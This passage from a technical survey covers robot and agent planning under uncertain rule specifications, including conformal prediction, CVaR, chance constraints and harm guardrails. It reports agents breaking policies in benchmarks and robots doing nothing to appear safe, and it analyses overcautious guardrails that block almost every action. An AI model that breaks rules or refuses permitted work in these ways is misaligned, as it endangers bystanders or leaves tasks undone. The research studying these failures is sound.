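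The guarantee cannot exceed the plan's expected satisfaction, which is the exact probability of satisfying the true formula. A user who trusts the whole belief and cares only about that probability should therefore maximize expected satisfaction. The conjunction is more useful to someone who trusts the set but not the individual probabilities. If the user knows only that the three candidates together have a probability of at least 0.9, Plan C satisfies the true formula with probability at least 0.63. Plan B might never satisfy it, because φ3 could account for the entire 0.9.

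Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. If a decision maker knows only that a set contains the truth with probability 1 − δ, and δ is below 0.5, the best guarantee comes from maximizing the worst result over the set. For formulas, this means applying maximin to the members of S. The lowest p_i in S is never below q, so maximin guarantees at least as much as the conjunction. The conjunction is stricter, but every run that satisfies it complies with all the formulas in S.

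### The cost of extra rules

Once a candidate is in S, its exact probability no longer matters. Suppose φ3 has a probability of 0.11 and δ is 0.1. The other two candidates total only 0.89, which is below the required 0.9, so φ3 stays in S and the robot takes the detour (plan C). Plan C satisfies the true formula with probability 0.70, compared with 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.85 for plan B. Maximizing expected satisfaction would favor the detour only if φ3 had a probability above 0.26.

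The restrictions add up when the candidates contain different precautions. In the earlier example, three of the four candidates require a scan, and each of those three bans a different place. With δ = 0.1, all four belong to S, so the robot has to scan the parcel and avoid all three places, although at most one of the bans applies. If every route to the office passes through one of these places, no plan satisfies the conjunction, even if the robot could satisfy each candidate on its own.

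The same example also shows an advantage over the most-likely criterion, whose plan skipped the scan because the scanning rule's probability was split among three candidates. The candidates outside S have a total probability of at most δ, so if a clause has a marginal probability above δ, at least one candidate that implies it is in S. Any plan that satisfies the conjunction therefore satisfies the clause, however many candidates share its probability.

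### When the candidates conflict

If no trace satisfies the whole conjunction, the simplest repair is to drop the least probable formula and try again. Suppose the candidates are:

- Deliver and never enter corridor c, with probability 0.40.
- Deliver and inspect corridor c, with probability 0.35.
- Scan, then deliver, and inspect corridor c, with probability 0.25.

The first candidate contradicts the other two. After the robot drops the third, the first two still conflict, so it also drops the second and keeps only the first, which has probability 0.40. It would do better to choose the heaviest compatible subset, the set with the highest total probability among those whose formulas one trace can satisfy together. Here that subset contains the second and third candidates, whose probabilities total 0.60.

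The planner doesn't have to test all 2^n subsets of the n candidate formulas. Each terminal state of the specification automaton corresponds to a set of satisfied candidates, so the planner only needs to find the reachable terminal state whose set has the highest total probability. If actions always succeed, this gives the same result as maximizing expected satisfaction, which scores a trace by the total probability of the formulas it satisfies.

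When actions can fail, compatibility is a matter of degree. All three delivery formulas are compatible, but no plan has more than a 0.70 probability of satisfying all three. A user who requires a joint probability of at least 0.9 would have to settle for φ1 and φ2, and the robot would follow plan B.

Some rules may be too important to drop, however improbable they are. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) and its successor, *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), distinguish hard specifications, which a controller must satisfy, from soft ones, which it should satisfy as well as possible. Both papers turn the search for a controller up to a given size into a partial weighted MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy every hard clause while maximizing the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.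 An engineer could treat a rule that prevents injuries as hard and weight the other candidates by their probabilities. The 2018 paper instead uses its weights to rank outcomes lexicographically, so that a gain on a more important level outweighs any loss on lower ones.

A planner can also drop the requirement that a single run satisfy every formula in the set. If one candidate requires the robot to enter corridor c and another forbids it, no run can satisfy both, so the conjunction has q = 0. Under maximin, the robot would choose between them by tossing a fair coin, and could still satisfy each with probability up to 0.5.

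### The criterion called "chance constrained"

Shah and colleagues define a "chance constrained" criterion that uses the same high-probability set but does not require the robot to satisfy every formula in it. They describe δ as the maximum probability of failure. A trace's score rises by b_i for each formula in the set that it satisfies and falls by b_i for each one that it violates, so the robot may violate one formula to score more on the others.

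With δ = 0.1 in the delivery example, the set contains all three formulas and the criterion reduces to expected satisfaction. It therefore selects plan B, while the conjunction selects plan C. Plan B fails with probability 0.24, more than twice the supposed maximum.

Conflicting rules have the same effect. In the example with candidate probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, a δ of 0.1 removes only the first candidate. The remaining two contradict each other, so the agent satisfies the more probable one and has a 0.2 chance of violating the true formula. A true chance constraint, which the next section covers, would rule out any policy whose probability of failure exceeds the limit.

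The weighted sum and the conjunction agree when the robot can satisfy every formula in the set without a penalty. Shah and colleagues tried δ = 0.3 on the task with three locations to visit. The resulting set excluded the least probable location, and the agent always visited the other two.

Discarding formulas also reduces computation. In the table-setting task, setting δ = 0.1 kept 4 of the 25 candidates and shrank the automaton from 3,025 states to 449. Setting δ = 0.3 kept three formulas and gave an automaton with 353 states. The true formula was the fourth most probable, so only the first set included it.

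### Choosing the set with the plans in mind

Choosing candidates in order of probability ignores how hard they are to satisfy. Suppose the belief in the delivery example is (0.5, 0.24, 0.26) and δ is 0.3. The two most probable candidates, φ1 and φ3, total 0.76, and the best plan for both is D, with q = 0.80. But φ1 and φ2 total 0.74, which also exceeds the required 0.7, and plan B satisfies both with probability 0.95.

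Kiyani and colleagues show how to find the better set. For each action, they calculate the highest level of utility it reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, known in finance as the value at risk. They choose the action with the highest such level and define the set as all the outcomes under which that action reaches that level. With p_i as the utility, the levels are 0 for plan A, 0.95 for B, 0.70 for C and 0.80 for D, so the robot follows plan B and the set is φ1 and φ2. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also states that the best value at risk equals the best worst-case utility over any set with enough probability.

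However, this method drops rules because they are inconvenient. Here it discards the ban on the corridor, even though the ban is more probable than the scanning rule, because obeying the ban makes the robot late more often. That choice is hard to defend if entering the corridor could hurt someone.

### Conformal prediction for translated instructions

The guarantee requires that S contain the true formula with probability 1 − δ, which a translator's scores may not ensure. For example, the scores from Fushimi and colleagues' parser are unchecked, so a set with 90% of the total score may contain the true formula more or less than 90% of the time.

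Conformal prediction builds sets without relying on accurate scores. It needs n calibration examples with known answers and works in three steps:

1. For each example, calculate a score that is higher the less well the correct answer fits the model's output.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, keep every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

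If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. That score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st lowest calibration score.

Sundarsingh and colleagues apply this to their symbol-by-symbol translator. Their system asks a language model each question ten times and uses the share of responses that give an answer as its confidence in that answer. The score of a calibration instruction is 1 minus the lowest share that either of two models gave to the correct symbol at any step. An entire instruction counts as one example because the questions within a translation depend on earlier answers.

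For a new instruction, if only one symbol is within the threshold, the system accepts it. If there are several, it keeps those that are also plausible under the second model, and if more than one remains, it asks the user. The resulting formula is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over instructions from the same distribution as the calibration examples, provided the user picks the right answer whenever the system offers it.

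| Target | Success with second model | Formulas needing user help | Success without second model | Formulas needing user help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Each figure comes from ten rounds of 20 test instructions, so shortfalls of less than a percentage point are unsurprising. The second model mainly saves the user's time. Success can fall well below the target when the instructions change, as the earlier tests on unfamiliar tasks showed. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that a new user can have the same effect by interpreting an ambiguous "while" differently from the person who labeled the calibration examples.

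An average guarantee also allows errors to cluster around one action. A translator that is right 95% of the time overall might be wrong much more often on the instructions that send the robot through corridor c. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. The method may then have to use larger sets or fall back on a default action.

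Wang and colleagues calibrate the decision to accept or withhold a single translation instead of building a set. Their system scores each translation in two ways, by turning the formula back into English and comparing the result with the instruction, and by checking whether five repeated translations agree. It then chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(number of accepted errors in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1)

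stays within the risk budget. With 200 examples and a budget of 0.10, it can accept up to 19 errors.

The budget limits the probability, averaged over all incoming instructions, that a translation is both accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted translations can be higher. In a test on STL with a translator that was wrong 48% of the time, the system accepted 34.7% of translations at a budget of 0.10, so it would have met the budget even if 29% of the accepted formulas had been wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration examples. A threshold calibrated on one level of difficulty produced a risk of 0.151 on another, and a filter for unfamiliar instructions did not reduce that risk.

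A planner that executes only one formula could use a whole set by planning for the conjunction of its formulas. The robot could do this instead of asking the user, at least when the set is small and consistent. But the safe guarantee is then the average of q minus δ, because the set may miss the true formula for the instructions that are easiest to carry out.

Some conformal methods produce sets of labels rather than sets of formulas. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), each trace has one of two labels, and the set contains the possible labels for that trace. The set covers the correct label with high probability, but this does not guarantee the same coverage for the true formula.

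### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Researchers applied similar caution to reward functions before they applied it to formulas. The 2017 paper *Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In its main example, the designer rewards reaching a target and prefers dirt to grass, but never considers lava. The training map has no lava, so rewards that penalize lava explain the designer's choice as well as rewards that don't. The robot samples several possible rewards from its belief and plans for the worst of them. On maps that were 5% lava, it generally avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the written reward often drove through it.

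The paper compares two ways of defining the worst case. The first uses the single worst reward for the whole path, as maximin does. The second uses the worst reward at each step, which is more conservative and closer to a conjunction, because the robot avoids anything that any sampled reward penalizes. The second method worked much better in the experiments. The paper suggests this is because a small sample may not contain one reward that is pessimistic about every type of terrain.

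Sampling can also miss an important candidate. Ten samples from the delivery belief would leave out φ3 with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. The method also assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a good approximation of it. Even then, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, which could include valuable things like a pot of gold as well as dangers like lava.

### Bounding harm under an unknown hypothesis

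*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of plausible hypotheses to decide whether an action is safe enough. Each hypothesis, called a theory, gives a probability that the action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if any theory in the set puts this probability above a chosen limit. Theories can differ in how they interpret a safety rule as well as in how they describe the world.

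The set contains each theory whose probability, divided by the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones, is at least α. In the delivery example, this ratio is 1 for φ1, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for φ2 and 0.2 for φ3, so an α of 0.1 keeps all three. If harm means breaking a prohibition or an ordering, only plan C meets a strict limit on harm.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every moment, however long the agent keeps learning. The inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory keeps at least δ times its prior probability, which is more than α, and so stays in the set.

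The result does not require independent observations, but the true theory must be on the list with a nonzero prior. Long lists also require very small values of α. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten options and "exploded" if its reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally probable reward vectors, so a δ of 0.1 would require an α below about 0.0001. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, and values in between gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over all the theories.

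Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behavior might help. More data shrink the set only if the theories predict different observations. Rival task rules predict the same observations unless someone gives the robot feedback, so without feedback its set stays the same no matter how many parcels it delivers.

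## Limiting the probability and severity of a violation

Satisfaction probabilities count a late parcel and a trip through a forbidden corridor as equally bad failures. A planner can treat them differently if it measures task completion separately from breaches of prohibitions.

### Splitting each formula into a task and a rule

All three candidates in the delivery example have the same task part, F deliver. In φ3 the rule part is G ¬c. In φ2 it is the ordering ¬deliver U scan, which a robot that never moves violates because U requires a scan eventually. Replacing U with the "weak until" operator W removes that requirement: ¬deliver W scan holds if the robot scans before it delivers, or if it never delivers. This does not change φ2 as a whole, because F deliver already requires a delivery, but the robot can now violate the rule part only by doing something. Similarly, Peng, Wang and colleagues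 (2026) write all the rules in *MANIGUARD*, a set of safety tests for robot arms, with G and W so that every violation shows up at the step where it happens.

With each formula split this way, the completion and breach of each plan are:

| Plan | Completion | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| A: corridor, no scan | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B: scan, corridor | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| C: scan, long way | 0.70 | 0 |
| D: long way, no scan | 0.80 | 0.24 |
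| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Plan D's breach is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, the probability that φ2 is true and the robot delivers an unscanned parcel. Plan B is better than plan D on both measures, and plan C completes more than standing still with the same breach. Averaging over the belief can therefore eliminate plan D, which comparing satisfaction vectors could not do. This result depends on the belief, because if φ2 and φ3 each had a probability of 0.25, plan B's breach would be 0.25 and plan D's would be 0.20.

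The specification automaton records a candidate formula as violated if progression has reduced it to "false", and as unfinished if it is still pending when the run ends. The probabilities of completion and violation are therefore both sums of flows in the linear program, and a planner can maximize the first while limiting the second.

Suppose the user limits breach to 0.10. Plan C is the only useful single plan that complies, but choosing between B and C by a fair coin toss gives a breach of exactly 0.10 and completes 82.5% of deliveries. Moving from C toward B raises completion by 1.25 percentage points for each percentage point of added breach, while moving from B toward A raises it by only about 0.17.

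In robot tests, a single success rate can conceal many violations. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, ran four robot control models on 97 simulated tasks, such as moving a can that has a bottle resting on it. The robots completed the task in 33.74% of runs, but they did so without violating the safety condition in only 9.84% of runs. The gap is wide partly because every task has a direct but unsafe solution. In Peng and colleagues' tests, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule.

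Software agents show a similar gap. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) reports that web agents followed the policies in force in fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they completed successfully. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the agents obeyed every prohibition in 84.8% to 95.2% of the tasks that included prohibitions. Their rate of full success was 8.8 to 20.0 percentage points lower on those tasks than on the rest, though the prohibitions may not have caused the difference.

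### Putting a price on a breach

One way to use the split is to penalize breaches. Suppose a run scores 1 if it satisfies the true formula, 0 if the robot only fails to deliver on time, and −L if it commits a breach. Plan B then averages 0.76 − 0.20L and plan C averages 0.70, so C overtakes B once L exceeds 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. The detour is therefore the better choice even if the drop in score from a late delivery to a breach is only about a third of the drop from success to a late delivery.

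An improbable rule can still change which plan is best, but only if breaking it would do great harm. If φ3 has a probability of 0.001, plan C is better than plan B only when L exceeds about 249. Maximin selects plan C at that probability even if a violation is trivial.

The loss can differ from rule to rule, since skipping a scan might lead to a few minutes of paperwork while entering the corridor might injure someone. It can also differ within a rule, though under G ¬c one second in the corridor and ten minutes there count as the same violation. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures severity by degrees. Its monitor tracks quantities such as the clearance between a robot and an obstacle, and places a warning zone just inside each limit. The measured severity rises the further the robot goes into the zone and the longer it stays. Two robots can therefore finish the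 same task without a violation but score very differently, if one keeps its distance and the other stays close to the limit throughout.

A designer can limit severity and probability together. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines each constraint by a cost, a budget for that cost and an allowed probability of going over the budget. For the corridor, the cost could be the time spent inside, the budget five seconds and the allowed probability 1%.

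### Two kinds of chance constraint

"The probability of failure must be at most ε" can mean two things when both the world and the rule are uncertain. The simpler version combines the two uncertainties into one probability:

Σ b_i (1 − p_i) ≤ ε.

This is linear in the satisfaction probabilities, so it adds one constraint to the linear program. In the delivery example, every policy fails at least 24% of the time, so none can meet a limit of 0.10 on all failures. The same limit on breach alone is feasible, as the coin toss between B and C shows.

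The nested version treats the two uncertainties separately. The formulas that the policy satisfies with probability at least y must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε under the belief. Plan B meets this requirement for ε = 0.2 and y = 0.95, because it satisfies φ1 and φ2 with probability 0.95 and their total probability is 0.8.

A plan can have a low overall breach but a high breach under one candidate formula. The coin toss between B and C, for example, has an overall breach of 0.10, but if φ3 is true the robot enters the forbidden corridor in half its runs. Suppose the user instead requires the breach to be at most 0.10 with probability at least 0.9 under the belief. The limit must then hold under all three candidates, because without φ2 or φ3 the remaining candidates have a total probability of at most 0.8. The robot can therefore use the corridor in only a tenth of its runs, and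 the best lottery completes about 74% of deliveries.

If the user fixes ε and the planner maximizes y, the answer is the value at risk, the measure that Kiyani and colleagues used to choose a set of formulas. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a version by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor called the percentile criterion. They proved that maximizing it is NP-hard in general, though efficient methods exist when the uncertain rewards follow a Gaussian distribution. With a list of formulas, the hard part is deciding which candidates to give up. Once the planner has picked a set with enough total probability, a linear program can maximize the lowest p_i in it, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. With three candidates, the planner can try every set.

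For uncertain transition probabilities, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the problem by planning for the worst case within a set of plausible models. This is tractable if the worst case can vary independently for each state and action. A hidden formula doesn't meet this condition because it stays the same for the whole run.

More recent work mostly applies value at risk to uncertainty about the world. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) explains that ordinary dynamic programming fails because value at risk does not add up over steps. Its method fixes a target reward, minimizes the probability of falling short of it, and then adjusts the target. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) considers a robot that must satisfy a known formula while unsure of its position.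 There, a lower bound on the value at risk of a safety margin is equivalent to a chance constraint on that margin.

Another weakness of value at risk is that it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are beyond the cutoff. With ε = 0.2, plan B scores 0.95 whether it would satisfy φ3 half the time or never.

### Averaging over the worst part of the belief

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the cases beyond the cutoff by averaging them. At the 20% level, a policy's CVaR is its average satisfaction probability over the 20% of the belief where that probability is lowest. For plan B, that 20% is exactly φ3, which the plan satisfies with probability 0, so its CVaR is 0. Plan C's CVaR is 0.70.

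CVaR over the worst 20% is also the lowest expected satisfaction across all beliefs that multiply each candidate's original probability by at most five. CVaR therefore lies between two earlier criteria. It equals expected satisfaction when taken over the whole belief, and the maximin score when taken over a small enough fraction. If φ3 had a probability of only 0.001, plan B's CVaR over the worst 20% would be about 0.945, and the robot would take the corridor.

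Brown and colleagues combine CVaR with the average. Their objective is

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the average gets. They developed it for a belief over reward functions, but one can use satisfaction probabilities in the same way. Plan B then scores 0.76λ and plan C scores 0.70 for every λ. The robot chooses B only if λ exceeds 0.70 / 0.76, or about 0.92. Averaging over a larger part of the belief makes the criterion less cautious. Over the worst half, plan B's CVaR is 0.57 and the threshold for λ falls to about 0.68.

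Sorting the candidates inside an optimization would be awkward, because their order depends on the policy. Brown and colleagues avoid it with a formula from finance that turns CVaR into a maximization. With q for the worst fraction, the linear program becomes:

- **Maximize** λ Σ b_i p_i + (1 − λ)(σ − Σ b_i z_i / q)
- **Shortfalls:** z_i ≥ σ − p_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every i
- **Flow and satisfaction constraints:** as before

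The variable σ is a cutoff and z_i is the amount by which p_i falls below it. For plan C, the best cutoff is 0.70, with no shortfalls. For plan B, a cutoff of 0.95 leaves a shortfall of 0.95 under φ3, which gives 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.95 / 0.2 = 0. Maximizing CVaR adds only σ and one variable per candidate to the program, so it avoids the exponential search that value at risk can require.

### How the weight changes behavior

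Brown and colleagues tested their method on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in aging machines. Leaving old parts in place costs little on average but occasionally costs a great deal. They drew 2,000 possible cost functions and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. The best policy never replaced anything at λ = 1. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four age groups and sometimes in the two next-oldest. Policies for values in between performed slightly worse on average but much better in the worst cases.

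Their second test shows that the choice of what to average matters too. An agent saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares, and could not tell how bad the red ones were. With λ = 0, an agent that maximized its own average reward over the worst 5% of possible rewards took a shortcut through a red square, because the white squares might be bad as well. An agent that instead maximized its reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red entirely. Comparing the agent with the demonstrator makes departures from the demonstration look risky, which suits a teacher who avoided red deliberately but not one who did so by chance.

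Brown and colleagues point out that neither version guarantees safety. A rule missing from the belief does not affect CVaR, however harmful breaking it would be.

Linear programming also requires a finite model with known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Its agent learns by trial and error and scores the same practice runs under every possible reward function. It then finds the fraction of reward functions under which the policy scores worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those as well as on average. This takes more computation but no extra practice runs.

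Later methods differ in which uncertainty they apply CVaR to. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent computes the CVaR of each action's expected reward under its current belief, and updates the belief as it learns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes averaging over the worst fraction of a language model's responses, as scored by a learned reward model. This protects against unlucky responses but not against a mistaken reward model. In the delivery example, if CVaR is taken over the worst 20% of runs instead of the worst 20% of the belief, plans B and C both score 0 because each fails in more than 20% of runs, so the criterion no longer distinguishes delivering a parcel late from using a forbidden corridor.

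Language model training also uses simpler ways to combine several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple k of the variance. With the third rule, plan C would overtake plan B once k exceeded about 0.42. But this rule penalizes deviations above the average as well as below it. A policy with satisfaction vector (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) is never worse than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), yet under the delivery belief the rule would rank it lower if k exceeded 4. CVaR does not have this problem, because raising an entry of the vector never lowers the CVaR.

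### Planning with a stated probability of safety

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, apply a chance constraint to robots that learn physical limits, such as the size of an obstacle, from demonstrations. An earlier method planned only paths that satisfied every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, which is impossible in most realistic settings. A few demonstrations in a cluttered home give no information about most of the obstacles there, so the region that is safe under every possibility can be tiny or split into pieces.

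Their planner therefore accepts a stated risk. It works as follows:

1. It assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have lowered its cost without violating a constraint. If a demonstrator swings wide, something probably blocks the shorter path.
2. It finds all the constraints that would explain the demonstrations and, in the main experiments, treats them as equally probable.
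3. It chooses a path and a set of these constraints together. The path must comply with every constraint in the set, and the set must have a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The planner builds the set from box-shaped regions of possible constraints so it can calculate the probability exactly. This may give the path a higher cost than necessary, but the path is at least as likely to be safe, under the belief, as stated. If the user gives no ε, the planner can look for the smallest one that still lets the robot reach its goal. It can also minimize the path's cost divided by its probability of being safe.

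Chou and colleagues compared their method with an optimistic planner, which ignored most of the uncertainty, and with a different second method in each test:

| Test | Measure | Chou and colleagues | Second method | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload | Average violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (obeys sampled constraints) | 9.10 |
| Seven-joint arm near a shelf | Joint movement, radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations) | 143.31 |
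| Quadrotor in a maze | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (obeys all possible constraints) | 5.51 |

In the first test, the full size of an obstacle and the quadrotor's thrust limit were both uncertain, and the quadrotor had too little time to allow for every possibility. Its first plan was to fly over every possible obstacle at the risk of exceeding the thrust limit, which complied with 69.10% of the possible constraints. If that plan failed, the quadrotor updated its belief and switched to a backup. By the researchers' own probabilities, it would reach the goal with at most one violation about 86% of the time.

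In the maze, the quadrotor that obeyed every possible constraint used almost five times as much effort as the one that allowed a limited risk of violation. The guarantee for the arm test is weaker because that planner used 100 sampled constraints instead of the whole belief.

In both quadrotor tests, the researchers drew the true constraints from the robot's belief, so the results show how well the method works when the belief is right. The quadrotor could also sense a collision, whereas the delivery robot cannot sense whether corridor c is forbidden. Chou and colleagues list beliefs over temporal logic formulas as future work.

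### Later work on learned constraints

Boxes describe complicated obstacles poorly. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) replaced the boxes with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and the uncertainty of each estimate. Their planner calculates the probability that a whole path is safe, which is stricter than checking each point separately because small risks add up. They required a probability of at least 0.9, and the paths they showed for a simulated car and quadrotor were all safe.

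They also measured how caution affected errors across individual states. On the car's map, the model's best estimate wrongly marked 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. Adding a margin of two standard deviations cut the share wrongly marked safe to 0.07% but raised the share wrongly marked unsafe to 65%. Most of the newly excluded area was far from any demonstration, where the model had little evidence either way.

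More demonstrations would shrink that area. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) looks for start and goal points between which a new demonstration is likely to pass close to the unknown boundary. Both points must be safe with at least a chosen probability under the current model, so a chance constraint also limits which demonstrations the learner can request.

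*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint-learning methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. For a car heading for a wall, these include every state in which it can no longer stop in time. Those states depend on the car's brakes, so a constraint learned from one car can be too cautious for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse brakes. A safety probability calculated for one car does not carry over to a car with different brakes.

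### Who should set the limit

In all these methods, the limit on risk has to come from outside the belief, which can indicate how likely a rule is but not how much harm a breach would do. Brown and colleagues compare a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can carry on. But a car that is too cautious might never merge onto a busy highway.

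The parcel's recipient is not always the right person to choose, because the harm may fall on someone else. If corridor c is closed to protect patients, taking the shortcut benefits the recipient but puts the patients at risk. It seems reasonable to let the recipient decide how much delay is acceptable and let whoever is responsible for the patients set the limit on entering the corridor. This requires a separate limit for each rule rather than a single λ.

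How the question is asked also matters. Few people could say whether their λ is above or below 0.92, but most could choose between a plan with a 95% chance of delivering on time and a 20% chance of using a forbidden corridor, and a plan with a 70% chance of delivering on time and no such risk.

A limit must also state the period it covers. Suppose the robot tosses a coin between plans B and C before each of 100 deliveries. The probability of a breach is 0.10 per delivery, but the probability of at least one breach in the series is close to 0.20, the probability that φ3 is true. If φ3 is true, the robot enters the forbidden corridor about 50 times.

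### Why a limit on breach alone rewards inaction

Standing still has a breach of 0, so it meets any limit. A planner that only minimizes breach ranks standing still and plan C equally, and even a small penalty for energy use would keep the robot at the depot.

Robot tests show the same effect. Some of the models that Peng and colleagues tested appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in many runs they never touched a relevant object. When they did, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. After training on safe demonstrations, one model engaged with the task in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Its violation rate over all runs greatly understates this improvement, since it fell only from about 22% to 18%.

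Safety instructions can produce a misleading gain in the same way. When Luo and colleagues told their robots about the specific hazard in each task, the share of runs that completed the task unsafely fell from 23.90% to 16.11%, but mostly because the robots completed fewer tasks overall. The share that completed the task safely also fell, from 9.84% to 5.91%.

One correction, used in *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026), is to divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule came into play, for example each time the robot grasped an object it had to hold steady. A robot that never grasps anything then gets no credit for never dropping anything. This rate helps to compare robots, but as a planning objective it could still reward a robot for attempting only the easiest tasks.

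Lyu and colleagues report that weaker models tended to fail more dangerously, not more cautiously, so inactivity does not explain every failure. For this reason, they report safe and unsafe failures separately. In an emergency, a pilot who does nothing may break no prohibition and still lose the aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, also puts "safe but incomplete" runs in a separate category.

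For planning, the remedy is to set a target for completion as well. A robot that maximizes completion subject to a limit on breach stands still only if no policy that completes more meets the limit. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's planner can also minimize risk while requiring the robot to reach its goal. If the delivery robot had to complete at least 90% of deliveries, the lowest possible breach would be 0.16, achieved by following plan B with probability 0.8 and plan C with probability 0.2.

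## What the experiments show

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) experimentally compares the most-likely criterion, expected satisfaction, coverage and its own "chance constrained" criterion, which adds up probabilities within the high-probability set. The experiments began with a small artificial world and then moved to a robot arm that sets a table. This is an early result, and nobody seems to have published a later direct comparison on candidate formulas.

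### Four artificial cases

The artificial world has a starting point and four places, and an agent can go directly to any of the four from anywhere else. The agents learned by Q-learning and picked actions with a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, an agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate and chooses about evenly between actions with equal estimates.

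The four cases differ in how the sets of traces that satisfy each candidate relate to one another. In the simplest case, the candidates are nested and the strictest is the most probable. Shah and Shah's workshop poster gives an example with three candidates: visit three places in a fixed order (probability 0.8), visit all three in any order (0.15), or visit at least one of them (0.05). A run that follows the fixed order satisfies all three candidates, so every criterion leads to the same behavior.

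The criteria lead to different behavior when the loosest of the nested candidates is the most probable. A second poster by Shah and Shah (2019), also called *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, assigns a probability of 0.8 to visiting one place, 0.15 to visiting all three and 0.05 to visiting them in order. Under the most-likely criterion, that one place is the only one the agent is sure to visit. Under expected satisfaction or coverage, the agent visits all three in order, even though the order is unlikely to be required, because following it takes at most a few extra moves.

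In this case, an agent using the high-probability set follows the fixed order if δ is below 0.05, visits the three places in any order if δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and otherwise has to visit only one. Shah and colleagues describe the agent as relaxing when its risk tolerance is "decreased", but by their definition it relaxes when the tolerance increases.

The overlapping case is the earlier example with three locations, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. No candidate implies another, but one run can satisfy them all. The agent was sure to visit one location under the most-likely criterion, two with δ = 0.3, and all three under either expected satisfaction or coverage.

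The partly incompatible case is the earlier example in which two candidates, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, conflict with a third. The agent satisfied the two improbable candidates under coverage and the probable one under expected satisfaction. The paper prints the same formula for both improbable candidates, which must be a slip, since they require different places in both the accompanying text and the first poster. The slip matters because if the two formulas were identical, coverage would favor them only because it counted one rule twice.

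The probabilities make it possible to work out how often each criterion is sure to satisfy the true formula:

| Relation between candidates | Most likely | Expected satisfaction | Coverage | High-probability set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, strictest most probable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (δ = 0.1) |
| Nested, loosest most probable | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 (δ = 0.1) |
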